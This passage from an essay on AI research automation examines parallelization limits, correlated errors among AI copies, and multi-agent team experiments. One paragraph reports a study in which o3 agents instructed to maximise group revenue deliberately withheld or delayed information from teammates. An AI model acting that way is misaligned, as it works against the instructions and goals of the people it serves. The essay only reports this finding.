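As long as *S* is below *P*, the standard formula holds and more researchers speed up progress. Once *S* passes *P*, further researchers add nothing until someone improves the tools. The sharp cut-off is a simplification, but it helps show what happens when research effort grows very quickly.

Trammell thinks this ceiling has seldom mattered so far, because tools and methods improved fast enough to keep a slowly growing human workforce busy. If so, economists lost little by leaving it out, but we can learn almost nothing from their data about where the ceiling is, because the number of researchers seldom reached it.

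The ceiling matters most for forecasts in which AI improves itself. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI copies, and those copies find still better algorithms. In some models this loop leads to a singularity, which here means that the curve goes to infinity at a finite date. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes a simple simulation in which AI fully automates software research and 5 percent of the work in other research sectors. The simulation reached a singularity within six years.

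Whether Trammell's ceiling would prevent this depends on how fast it rises. He distinguishes three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort, the ceiling never matters and the standard result survives.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort but still faster than the technology itself, progress accelerates, though less quickly.
- If it improves only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but the rate doesn't go on rising.

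In the idea production function, let *A* be the quality of AI software, and suppose the stock of chips is fixed, so that the number of copies grows in proportion to *A*. Without a ceiling, the growth rate of *A* is proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. If the ceiling is the tighter limit and rises as A^ρ, where ρ is below 1, the growth rate is proportional to A^(ρλ−β), and progress accelerates only if ρ is greater than β/λ.

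Chan and colleagues give figures that can be used in this condition. They average estimates from three branches of AI research to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and they assume that software quality currently doubles every 4.5 months. With these values and no ceiling, AI progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. Since β/λ is 0.72, progress accelerates only if the ceiling rises by more than 65 percent with each doubling of software quality.

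| Rise in the ceiling with each doubling of software quality | AI progress | Time until it is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent or more | accelerates as if there were no ceiling | about 1.5 years |
| 80 percent | accelerates more slowly | about 3 years |
| 65 percent | continues at a steady rate | never |

The last two rows assume that the ceiling is already the tighter limit at the start. The λ of 1.40 is also surprisingly high, since economists usually assume 0.75 for research as a whole. It would mean that AI researchers working at the same time help one another more than they duplicate one another's work. Chan and colleagues warn that the estimates come from years when computing power was also growing quickly, which probably makes the returns to research effort look better than they are. With a lower λ, the ceiling would have to rise faster.

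Nobody has measured how fast it does rise. Davidson and colleagues found that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. But those bottlenecks are tasks AI can't yet do, and even a fully automated laboratory would have steps that can't start until others finish. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, accept that the standard models may fail at extremely large amounts of research labour. Taken literally, those models imply that infinite labour would produce infinite progress in finite time. The researchers reject this because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can only run so fast.

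### Waiting for experiments

In AI research, the experiments themselves contain serial work. A training run is a long chain of computations in which each step starts from the result of the one before. More chips let a developer run more experiments in parallel, but Trammell points out that shortening each experiment takes better technology, such as faster chips.

Researchers cannot avoid the waiting by running every possible experiment at once and keeping the best result, because there are far too many. Trammell gives the example of a model with 10 trillion parameters. Even if each parameter were a single bit, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, a number with about three trillion digits. Light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross a store big enough to hold them all. Researchers therefore have to choose which experiments to run, and they can choose much better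 once they have seen the earlier results.

The longest wait at present is for training a new frontier model, which Chan and colleagues estimate takes three months or more. Developers can avoid part of this wait by improving a model after its main training run, or by finding methods that reach the same ability with less training. It is unclear how much of the wait these approaches can remove.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) analyses how such delays affect a feedback loop. He calls the time each round takes its generation time. Suppose AIs take two years to double the speed of computers. If they then run on the faster computers, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so an infinite number of doublings fits into four years. But if the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds fits into any period,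 and there can be no singularity however large the gain from each round.

Growth could still be very fast. If every round took three months and doubled progress, the 40 rounds in a decade would multiply it by about a trillion. Some loops are also much shorter than a training run, such as when an AI system improves the software tools it uses. Ord's result therefore rules out only the infinite part of the curve, which hardly anyone believed in, and leaves open how much progress comes before it. It also shows that the gain from each round and the length of the round are separate, though the usual equations merge them. Extra copies may increase the gain, but they can't make a round shorter than its serial steps.

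Thinking in parallel also requires coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they make different plans, learn from one another's results, spread out across promising directions and combine what they find. Software and good management can help with this, so coordination seems an easier limit to overcome than the time an experiment takes.

### Logarithmic returns

Forethought's MacAskill and Moorhouse tried a smoother model than a ceiling for research that gets harder to divide, in a footnote to their argument for a century of progress in a decade. They credit Trammell with the point behind it, which is that a growing population of AI researchers would first take on the tasks that are easiest to do in parallel. The remaining tasks would be harder and harder to do in parallel, until another researcher could do almost nothing useful except wait for experiments.

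To represent this, they made the growth rate of technology proportional to the logarithm of research effort:

growth rate = θ × ln(S)

The constant θ sets the scale, and the units of *S* are chosen so that the elasticity today is 0.75, as in the main calculation. The two formulas therefore give nearly the same result for a small increase in researchers, but they soon diverge as the increase gets larger. With the power law, ten times the researchers always make progress 5.6 times as fast. With the logarithm, each tenfold increase adds about 2.6 percentage points to annual growth.

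| Research effort | Speed of progress with the power law (λ = 0.75) | Speed with logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 1.7 times | 1.5 times |
| 10 times | 5.6 times | 2.7 times |
| 100 times | 32 times | 4.5 times |
| 10,000 times | 1,000 times | 7.9 times |
| 10 million times | 178,000 times | 13 times |

The last row shows the end of the decade in Forethought's conservative scenario. With logarithmic returns, technology is then growing at 19.6 percent a year instead of 1.5 percent. Neither column accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case for a tenfold speed-up no longer seems clear in this version, especially once that difficulty is included.

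Progress reaches 13 times its normal speed only at the very end of the decade, so the total for the decade is lower than the last row suggests. Starting from growth of 1.25 percent a year, as in the earlier calculations, logarithmic returns give about 70 years' worth of progress over the decade. With a β of 2.4 they give about 38 years' worth, compared with 280 under the power law. The total stayed above a century even with a pessimistic fixed λ, but it drops below a century if λ falls as the workforce grows.

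No one has shown that returns are logarithmic, and the formula can't be right as it stands, because it gives zero progress for a workforce about a quarter of today's size. At 4 percent growth a year, the world had a workforce that size some 35 years ago, and science was advancing then. A better curve would have to be less steep for small workforces and might also be less flat for large ones. The record of human research can't settle which formula is right, because the formulas differ by only about a tenth when the number of researchers doubles (first row of the table). A difference that small is easy to miss among everything else that affects growth over a generation.

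### Speed and number

AI copies can also work at a different speed from people. A faster copy finishes sooner when the thinking has to be done one step at a time, which adding more copies can't achieve.

Suppose a project takes one researcher 100 days. The researcher spends 20 days on thinking in which each step depends on the last, 70 days on thinking that a team could divide up, and 10 days waiting for experiments. Fifty copies at human speed would need 20 days for the serial thinking, about 1.4 days for the divided thinking and 10 days for the experiments, or about 31 days. A single copy that thinks 50 times as fast would finish in about 12 days. Fifty of these fast copies would take a little over 10 days, nearly all of it spent waiting for experiments.

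*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a thought experiment from 2025, tries to estimate how the speed and number of AI copies would together affect AI research. It compares three imaginary companies. NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after AI has taken over all its research, with copies that work 50 times as fast as people. SlowCorp is slower than NormalCorp by the same factor.

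| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | the median at a leading AI company | a normal mix after rapid hiring | equal to the world's 100 best |
| Nvidia H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

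Few people would expect SlowCorp to achieve much in its week, even with 500 million chips. The essay guesses that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's whole output in at most a tenth of its year. If having that much less speed, staff and talent makes a company at least ten times less productive, having that much more should make it at least ten times more productive. The essay's best guess is that AutomatedCorp would make about 20 times as much progress as NormalCorp.

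The numbers allow for diminishing returns to larger teams. The workforce grows fivefold in the first step and fiftyfold in the second. This implies that λ is 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 researchers and falls to 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000, since 5^0.7 and 50^0.3 are both about 3. If so, having 50 times as many researchers helps only about as much as having them think 3 times as fast, and most of the extra labour comes from the copies' faster thinking. Speed and number together would give a factor of about 150, even before counting the better researchers. The guess of 20 is much lower, presumably because AutomatedCorp has no more computing power for its experiments than NormalCorp.

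One reader of the essay objected that a thousand research groups might produce "the same 20 insights 50 times" and would get harder to manage as their number grew, so a tenfold speed-up was more likely than a twentyfold one. A reply to this objection accepted that crowding could be a serious problem in practice, but pointed out that AutomatedCorp's copies are also more capable and work 50 times as fast. Even with λ at 0.4, which the reply described as about the most pessimistic estimate in circulation, having 50 times as many workers would be equivalent to working about 5 times as fast, on top of the fiftyfold gain from speed.

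Another reader's objection to the comparison with SlowCorp seems more serious. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher, and nobody today would know how to use that many. Its week is also too short for a normal training run. AI companies have built their methods around the staff and chips they have, so any company would do badly if both suddenly changed. If AI research had developed with few people and enormous computing power, it would have found ways to train models in a day and to automate most of the tuning. Part of SlowCorp's failure therefore comes from the sudden change, so AutomatedCorp wouldn't necessarily gain as much as SlowCorp loses.

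The essay's main defence is that nothing is special about human speed. Aliens who had the same chips but thought 50 times more slowly than people might doubt that NormalCorp would be much faster than they were, and they would probably be wrong. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that returns to faster thinking run out at the human level, but it doesn't establish whether the gain is 5-fold or 20-fold. That depends on how discoveries build on one another. According to one reader, people who imagine a deep and narrow tree of discoveries expect workers' speed to make little difference, while those who imagine a wide one expect a much larger difference, because computing power can get around any slow step.

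Developers can, to some extent, choose between more copies and faster ones. The essay assumes that a copy working at human speed needs a fifth of an H100 chip and that one working 50 times as fast needs about ten. Two million chips could then run 10 million copies at human speed or 200,000 fast ones, and both groups would do the same total amount of thinking. With λ at 0.75, having 50 times as many copies speeds up research only as much as making each copy 19 times as fast, so the smaller, faster group would get further. In practice, chips produce fewer tokens in total when they produce each one quickly, which reduces this advantage. The advantage also shrinks once the fast copies spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

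### How far coordination could improve

Trammell thinks AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. A new copy can start with the same context as the others and immediately read their code and experiment records. It also presumably won't leave to found a competitor. He expects that switching from human to AI researchers could cause a large one-time increase in how many can usefully work together.

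How long such a jump would last depends on how fast the number of copies grows. Suppose it raised the ceiling a hundredfold, and research effort started at the old ceiling. Effort would reach the new ceiling in just under three years at Forethought's conservative rate of fivefold growth a year, or in about 17 months at 25-fold growth. After that, progress would again depend on how quickly the tools for working together improved.

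AI copies could also work on those tools. Trammell answers that this is a research problem like any other, with its own serial steps and a limit on how many researchers can usefully work on it. That is true, but most of the work is software, which developers can change and test quickly. It seems likely that the limit on shared thinking would rise much faster than it ever has for people, while the limit set by the length of experiments would rise more slowly.

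Trammell says that researchers have barely studied these limits. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. Fixing the time helps to separate the effect of crowding from the effect of new ideas getting harder to find. Researchers could then see how large a group can get before its agents mostly repeat one another's work, and how much that size changes with better coordination software.

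Past improvements in AI training could also help show how much research can be done in parallel. If most of the tricks that made training cheaper work independently of one another, separate teams could have found them at the same time. But if most work only in combination with earlier ones, researchers probably had to find them in order, and a million extra AI copies would not have found them much sooner.

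## What happens when more AI agents are put on one problem

Suppose a leading AI company could either make a hundred copies of Ava, its best machine-learning researcher, or hire a hundred more engineers. New hires become less able as a company hires more of them, but every copy would be as able as Ava. Although the copies would bring no new ideas or training, they could, like Ava, learn a new subfield when a project needed it. On this view, research effort grows almost in proportion to the number of copies.

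But all hundred Avas at the company would share the same blind spots. If Ava wrongly believes that a method can't work, nobody there will try it. Two or three Avas might do two or three times her work, but later ones would add less and less, because much of science has advanced through disagreement between people who think differently. Trammell has the same worry about AI, writing that instances of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 would have highly correlated biases even if each were as smart as Einstein. He suggests that quantum mechanics might have advanced faster with one Einstein and one Bohr than with a hundred Einsteins.

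A hundred copies of Ava lose little by thinking alike if they work on a hundred unrelated problems, but they could lose a great deal if they all work on the same one.

### Counting independent opinions

Suppose *N* copies estimate the same quantity, such as how much computing power a new training method would save, and someone averages their answers. Each answer has an error with variance σ². If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the average has a variance of σ²/*N*. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is σ² × (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)/*N*. The number of fully independent opinions that would be just as accurate is therefore

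effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Survey statisticians have used this correction since the 1960s, because a hundred interviews in one village tell them less than a hundred interviews across a country. (The letter ρ here is a correlation and has nothing to do with the exponent in Trammell's ceiling.)

As the number of copies *N* grows, the effective number of independent opinions approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the copies' errors. If that correlation is 0.2, a fifth of the variance comes from an error that all the copies share. Averaging can't remove that error, so even a very large number of copies is worth at most five independent opinions.

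| Correlation between copies | 10 copies | 100 copies | 10,000 copies | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The formula applies when copies answer the same question and someone averages the answers or takes a vote. It doesn't apply when each copy searches a different place. It also doesn't apply directly when someone can check the answers, since one correct answer is then enough. Even with checking, shared errors set a limit. If a common blind spot rules out the right approach on three problems in ten, the copies will solve at most seven in ten, however many there are.

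### The Ringelmann effect

In 1913 the French engineer Max Ringelmann reported that people pulling a load together each pull less hard than they do alone. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, looked for something similar in teams of 1 to 30 AI agents. They allowed the correlation to fall as the team grows, so that ρ = *c* × *N*^(−*b*). (They call the exponent β, which here already stands for the difficulty of finding ideas.) The effective number becomes

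effective number = N / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−b))

If *b* is zero, the effective number can't exceed 1/*c*. If *b* lies between zero and one, the effective number keeps growing, but only about as fast as *N*^*b*. Gains are proportional in the long run only if *b* is at least one.

Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Each agent first answered a question alone, then saw all the other agents' answers and could revise its own in two more rounds. The questions came from two multiple-choice tests of academic knowledge and a set of about a thousand word problems with numerical answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna counted how many effectively different answers each team gave. As teams grew, the number after debate levelled off at about 1.2 on both multiple-choice tests and 1.8 on the word problems.

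When agents worked on the word problems without seeing one another's answers, *b* was about 0.25, and thirty agents gave up to about six effectively different answers. At that value of *b*, doubling the team adds only 19 percent more. If the same curve held far beyond thirty agents, a million of them would give between 75 and 95 effectively different answers. Even that overstates the benefit, because wrong answers to a numerical problem can scatter over many values, which adds variety without making the team right more often. When Bertalanič and Fortuna instead measured how much agents tended to be right and wrong on the same problems, they found a hard ceiling with and without debate.

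Thirty agents that all know the answer will all give it, so agreement isn't a problem in itself. On one of the multiple-choice tests, the agents' agreement was already 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1 before the debate began, so debate could do little to reduce the variety of their answers. The control experiments are better evidence of whether discussion helps. In one, each agent saw only its own earlier answer and could reconsider it. This raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points. Accuracy with real debate was always within about 3 points of accuracy in this control, so most of the apparent benefit of discussion came from reconsidering the answer.

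Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute the ceiling to conformity. Each time a dissenting agent sees the majority's answer, it has some chance of adopting that answer. Suppose the chance is 10 percent and the agent sees the answers of nine other agents in each of two rounds, nearly all in the majority. Then only about 0.9^18, or 15 percent, of the original disagreement survives. The surviving share depends on the number of agents seen per round multiplied by the number of rounds, so showing each agent fewer answers over proportionally more rounds preserves no extra variety. The experiments matched this prediction closely.

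### The same idea at the same time

The models in these tests had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, apart from a check on one of Google's smaller commercial models, and each question had a single correct answer. Research is more open-ended, but Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggests that agents' work may not be much more varied there. In one experiment, 30 agents running on the same model began building a computer game together, and 18 of them created a branch of the code with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another, agents wrote short stories with no guidance on the subject, and several in different runs chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents each to make something impressive, more than half wrote one of two kinds of program. Although these agents could talk to one another, those with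 similar projects ran into similar failures.

If thirty agents all pick the same hypothesis to test, they do the work of one. Agents can also get in one another's way when they share equipment. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a computer system with limited capacity, and in one run they sent 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Agents that share chips for research experiments could have the same problem.

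Anthropic expects agents to behave less uniformly in ordinary use, because they will have different histories and won't all run on the same model. This seems right, since all the copies in these tests started from almost the same context, whereas a copy that has spent a week on one set of experiments has read things the others have not. For research, how much the copies diverge over a week of separate work probably matters more than how alike they are at the start.

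### Varying team size on short tasks

In some experiments, larger teams of agents do worse, which repetition alone would not explain, since it would only waste computing power. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) had one to eight copies of a model take turns discussing a question for three rounds, and then the first copy gave the final answer. They tested a small and a large version of both Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5. Teams of small models did worse than a single copy. For the large models, accuracy tended to rise with the first few agents and then fall.

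Longer discussions also mean more text to read, and models can lose track of long texts. To rule out this effect, Li and colleagues padded every discussion to the same length with filler. Qwen2.5-72B still scored 61 percent on abstract algebra with two agents, 73 percent with four and 65 percent with eight. But each subject had only 17 questions, which every team answered three times, for a total of 51 answers. Four agents gave just six more correct answers than two agents, and four more than eight agents. Llama-3.1-70B had a larger drop, losing 27 percentage points on a reasoning subject between one agent and eight. It's fairly safe to conclude that unstructured talk can hurt reasoning, but the best team size could easily not be four.

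*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) kept the team at ten agents and tested whether they would share what they knew. The team held 100 pieces of information, and each agent had two tasks at a time, each requiring four pieces. Requesting or sending a piece carried no penalty, and every agent was instructed to maximise the group's revenue. With perfect cooperation, a team completed about 204 tasks in twenty rounds. Teams of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79 percent of that number, teams of OpenAI's o3-mini 50 percent, and teams of o3, a more capable model than o3-mini, 17 percent.

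To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, o3 reached 95 percent of the maximum, which showed that it could do the tasks. When software made the requests and the agents only had to reply, o3 stayed at 15 percent because its copies withheld or delayed the information. Their written reasoning often showed that they did so on purpose. Copies with identical weights evidently don't always cooperate when told to, though all eight models in the study date from 2025 and newer ones may cooperate better.

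Fred Brooks pointed out in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a software project can slow it down. Wu, Liang and Hu tested this on AI agents in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026). They gave eight web applications to teams of 1 to 32 agents running on Kimi K2 and counted tokens. Tokens per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose.

The team size that used the fewest tokens per agent is not necessarily the best. The total number of tokens rose throughout, although the application to build stayed the same, so each added agent made the project more expensive. Tokens per agent may have fallen because each agent had less to do. The token count also doesn't measure how good the finished applications were. The later rise in tokens per agent fits Brooks's explanation that the number of possible conversations grows with the square of the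 number of workers. Eight agents form 28 pairs, and 32 agents form 496.

### Teams on longer projects

Short questions are a hard test for teams because there is little work to divide. Building software is more like research because it takes longer, splits into parts, and can fail where the parts meet. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with teams at building 50 complete web applications, using two strong models, OpenAI's GPT 6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In a team, a lead agent could delegate parts of the work to up to five others at once. The score was the share of tests that the finished application passed.

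| Model and reasoning effort | Score, single agent and team | Cost per application | Median time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 77.6% and 84.9% | $1.22 and $3.07 | 12.4 and 11.9 |
| GPT 6 Sol, maximum | 89.0% and 90.4% | $4.82 and $8.54 | 38.4 and 27.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5% and 91.2% | $4.08 and $9.10 | 20.3 and 26.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8% and 93.2% | $23.77 and $122 | 74.7 and 174.1 |

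Only the gain of 7.3 points for GPT 6 Sol at medium effort was statistically significant. In the other three comparisons, single agents already passed around 90 percent of the tests, so a team had little room to improve. Adding agents also takes more computing, because each one keeps its own copy of the specification and its own notes, and the system feeds all of this back into the model at every step. With Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, the helpers read a median of 224 million stored tokens per application, compared with 55 million for an agent working alone. A developer with a fixed number of chips would often get more done by giving each application to a single agent.

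GPT 6 Sol split the application among parallel helpers within minutes, while Opus 5.5 usually wrote a plan for how the parts would fit together and then sent out builders and testers one group after another. This made much of Opus 5.5's work serial again.

The two developers' models may not have had much practice at running a team, which seems to matter. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model for teamwork. One copy leads and can recruit up to eight others, which share a message board and files. During training, every agent received the same reward for the team's result, and a time limit encouraged them to work in parallel. On a set of olympiad-level mathematical proofs, the trained model scored 23.8 percent alone and 39.0 percent as a team. It did better as a team on 12 of 16 benchmarks and gained an average of 3.6 points across all 16, although teams didn't help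 with coding. Two other models did worse on 12 of the 16 benchmarks when organised the same way.

Most of the improvement came from more thinking rather than collaboration. A single agent allowed to write as many tokens as the whole team recovered about four fifths of the gain, and eight agents working separately, with a selector to choose among their answers, scored about as well as the team. But the team reached similar scores about three times as fast as the single agent and nearly twice as fast as the eight separate ones. That speed could still matter a great deal for research, where later work has to wait for the answer.

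During training, the teams changed how they divided work. At first, 71 percent of opening plans split the task by component. By the end only 36 percent did, and about half assigned some agents to build, others to test and others to review. The share of projects with at least one review by another agent rose from 40 to 67 percent. All nine agents had the same weights, so the builders, testers and reviewers differed only in their instructions and in what they had read.

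### When separate improvements add up

Dividing a task among agents helps little if the parts don't fit together afterwards. In *Local Work, Global Progress*, Ilin and Richtárik (2026) worked out when the parts do fit. In their setup, each agent searches for a better version of its own part of a shared solution while the other parts stay fixed. A checker then measures how much each proposed change would improve the whole solution, and a coordinator combines the changes that don't affect one another.

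In one illustration, three agents propose improvements worth 4, 3 and 2. The first interferes with the other two, which are independent of each other. The coordinator accepts the second and third, for a total of 5, and discards the first, even though it is the largest. If no parts interact, the coordinator can accept every proposal and the gains add up. If every part interacts with every other, it can safely accept only one proposal a round, and extra agents help only by making the best proposal a little better. Some improvements cannot be made this way at all, such as a change to the interface between two programs that works only if both owners make it at once.

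Ilin and Richtárik tested the method on planning routes for robots that must not collide. A team of three agents running on the open model GPT-OSS-120B found collision-free plans in every run, and its plans were better than those of a single agent in charge of all the robots. The team rarely avoided collisions when the agents were not told which collisions the checker had found between their own robots and other agents' robots. On a larger task, six agents finished about twice as fast as one. The search took about 30 percent less time when the coordinator could also accept proposals that might interfere with each other, provided the checker confirmed that the combination was an improvement.

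These speeds can be converted into elasticities for a rough comparison with the duplication exponent λ. Doubling the speed with six agents gives an elasticity of 0.39. If all nine of Zarov and colleagues' agents worked throughout, tripling the speed gives 0.5. GPT 6 Sol at maximum effort became 1.4 times as fast with up to six agents, an elasticity of 0.18, and the elasticity for Opus 5.5 was negative. All are below the 0.75 that economists assume for research as a whole. This is to be expected, because each group of agents worked on a single project, while researchers in an economy are spread over thousands. The results suggest that a developer with millions of copies should start many more projects before enlarging the teams.

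Agents can do well when the search area is large, as it is when looking for security flaws. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instructions, 15 open-source software projects to search and a forum where they could coordinate. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent made the final decision on each. Running on Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and they kept finding new ones at a roughly constant rate. Agents working independently found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, but they were limited to the core code, where the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token. The two groups had only 12 flaws in common, so the coordinated agents mostly found flaws that the independent agents had missed.

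### Mixed models, roles and shared notes

The most direct remedy for shared errors is to use different models. When Bertalanič and Fortuna built teams in equal parts from Qwen, Llama and Ministral models, the agents' errors became less correlated, enough for the teams to exceed the ceiling that single-model teams had reached. Nothing else they tried did this, including changes to how the agents communicated.

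Mixing families of models is hard to scale, however. If three families made completely independent errors and each had a ceiling of 1.8, a mixed team could reach 5.4. Going further would take more families, but only a handful of companies train the strongest models. Trammell expects developers to get around this eventually by training copies further on different material, since artificial networks are much easier to change than brains. AI teams could then become more diverse than human ones. This would answer the objection to a company of Avas, but it would require training many different Avas.

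Assigning roles to agents has had mixed results. Li and colleagues gave each agent a personality, a set of beliefs and a field of expertise, and accuracy still rose and fell with team size in the same way. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, it made little difference whether the agents organised themselves, had prescribed teams or reported to a chief executive. Roles seem to work better when agents with different roles investigate different things.

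Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AREAL-RSI*, tried this on a real problem in AI research, speeding up the small programs that run on AI chips. Every agent worked on the whole problem, but each had its own research direction, background knowledge and procedures. A leader passed findings between them, along with the conditions under which each held. It sent an unsolved difficulty to at most one other agent, so the whole team wouldn't chase the same uncertain explanation. The resulting programs ran in 1.9 to 27.5 percent less time than those from agents searching independently.

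Zhou and colleagues also tested shared notes without the specialised roles. The full system beat that version by between 1.3 and 33.9 percent. This range covers the same seven comparisons as the previous one, so in at least one of them the agents that only shared notes must have produced a program about a tenth slower than the independent agents' program. This is probably because sharing notes pulled the agents toward the same approach, as debate did in the tests on exam questions.

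Groups of agents also make worse decisions when they share too little information. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision, such as whom to hire. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, and facts only one agent knew favoured the right one. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, and groups on other Claude models between 17 and 36 percent. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Human committees make the same mistake. AI copies can avoid it more easily than people can, by giving one copy everything the others have read, if it all fits in that copy's context.

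Yadav and colleagues found that the right fix for a team depends on why it performs badly. Explicit rules (ask for what you need, send what others ask for, submit immediately) roughly doubled the output of models that had trouble carrying out the task. Models that had withheld information improved when they received a small bonus for each piece they sent.

Better organisation can greatly improve the results from the same models. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had a large group of agents rebuild the database program SQLite from its documentation alone. Its old system for organising the agents got so tangled that the company had to stop it before the second hour. With the same models and time budget, its new system passed 80 percent of a hidden set of tests in four hours. Newer models are also better at working together. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents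 worked for twelve hours. With 80 agents, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, respectively, but merged few of them. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, both worked on shared files and merged most of its changes.

Every group still produced a bad game, with a confusing interface and a design that didn't account for how fast people play. Anthropic attributed this to the models' poor taste in games, a weakness shared by all 80 agents in a group.

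## One better system or many more copies

Eight hundred agents with the same poor taste would probably have built another bad game, while one agent with better taste might have built a good one. A developer has to choose between more copies and a better model whenever the same chips could run either. The idea production function can't guide that choice, because it adds everyone's work into a single quantity, research effort, so enough weaker researchers always equal one strong one.

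### A crowd of freshmen

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to treating research effort as a single quantity. If it were one, some number of first-year computer-science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible.

The example fits AI copies better than it fits students. Among a million freshmen, a few would be exceptionally gifted, and after ten years some of them might know as much as Radford does. Copies of one model don't vary in talent this way, so even a large group of them wouldn't include a few exceptional ones who could match Radford.

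Whether numbers can make up for ability depends on the task. Freshmen could do much of the work on a research project. Radford would get more done with a hundred of them checking data, rerunning experiments and looking for bugs, but they would be much less useful in deciding what to try next.

### Kasparov against the World

MacAskill and Moorhouse of Forethought use a chess game to illustrate the value of ability. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the world champion, played over the internet against the World Team, whose moves were chosen by a vote open to anyone. On each turn, four strong players aged 14 to 19 each recommended a move, and the team had a day to vote. Microsoft, which hosted the game, counted more than 58,000 voters. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

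Few of those voters analysed the game in any depth. *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) reports that about 5,000 people voted on each move, and that 90 to 95 percent of them saw only the coaches' suggestions. A core of 10 to 20 people produced the regular, respected analysis on the game's bulletin board, so Kasparov was in effect playing a small group of good analysts.

Kasparov only narrowly beat the World Team. In *Kasparov versus the world*, Nielsen treats the game as a triumph of collaboration and gives much of the credit to Irina Krush, a 15-year-old coach. She collected the best ideas from the bulletin board and from grandmasters, and built a public tree of moves, replies and refutations so that nobody had to re-examine lines others had ruled out. From move 10 to move 50, the World played every move she recommended. Kasparov would ordinarily have beaten her easily,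 yet he said he often couldn't tell who was winning. An earlier World Team that was organised quite differently had lost badly to the former champion Anatoly Karpov.

The World Team's decline began with the voting. On move 51, a weaker move narrowly beat the one the analysts wanted, amid claims of ballot stuffing. On move 52, the voters rejected Krush's recommendation by a small margin. On move 54, they chose a move that lost in theory, when another would probably have drawn. Then an email did not reach Krush on time, the site never posted her next recommendation, and the voters chose a move that the analysts knew would lose quickly.

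A chess player who commented on Nielsen's essay thought the crowd had contributed little. He said that having a day per move removes much of Kasparov's advantage, since his opponents can consult books and try variations on a real board. He guessed that two grandmasters clearly weaker than Kasparov would be about equal to him if they analysed together, and that three would be the favourites. If so, extra players can make up for lesser ability in chess, but only if they are already close to the top.

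A larger crowd did better in 2025. Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, drew with more than 143,000 people and their five coaches, as TarjeiJS reported in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*. The crowd was lucky not to lose a piece on the fifth move, when 35 percent voted for a blunder that fell only 700 votes short of being played. Some voters may also have consulted chess programs, which by then were far stronger than Carlsen.

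Voting works well when voters' mistakes are spread across many options. Suppose half the voters pick at random among 30 legal moves and the other half split evenly between two sensible ones. Each sensible move then gets about 27 percent of the vote, and every other move gets less than 2 percent. Voting works badly when many people make the same mistake, as they did on Carlsen's fifth move, and copies of one model are especially likely to do so. Voting also can't produce a move that nobody has thought of.

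AI copies don't have to vote, however. They can share their analysis, as Krush's team did, and in many fields they can test an idea before committing to it. So the two games are weak evidence about the effect of group size, but better evidence that a group's results depend on its best members and on how it combines their work.

### Collective and quality superintelligence

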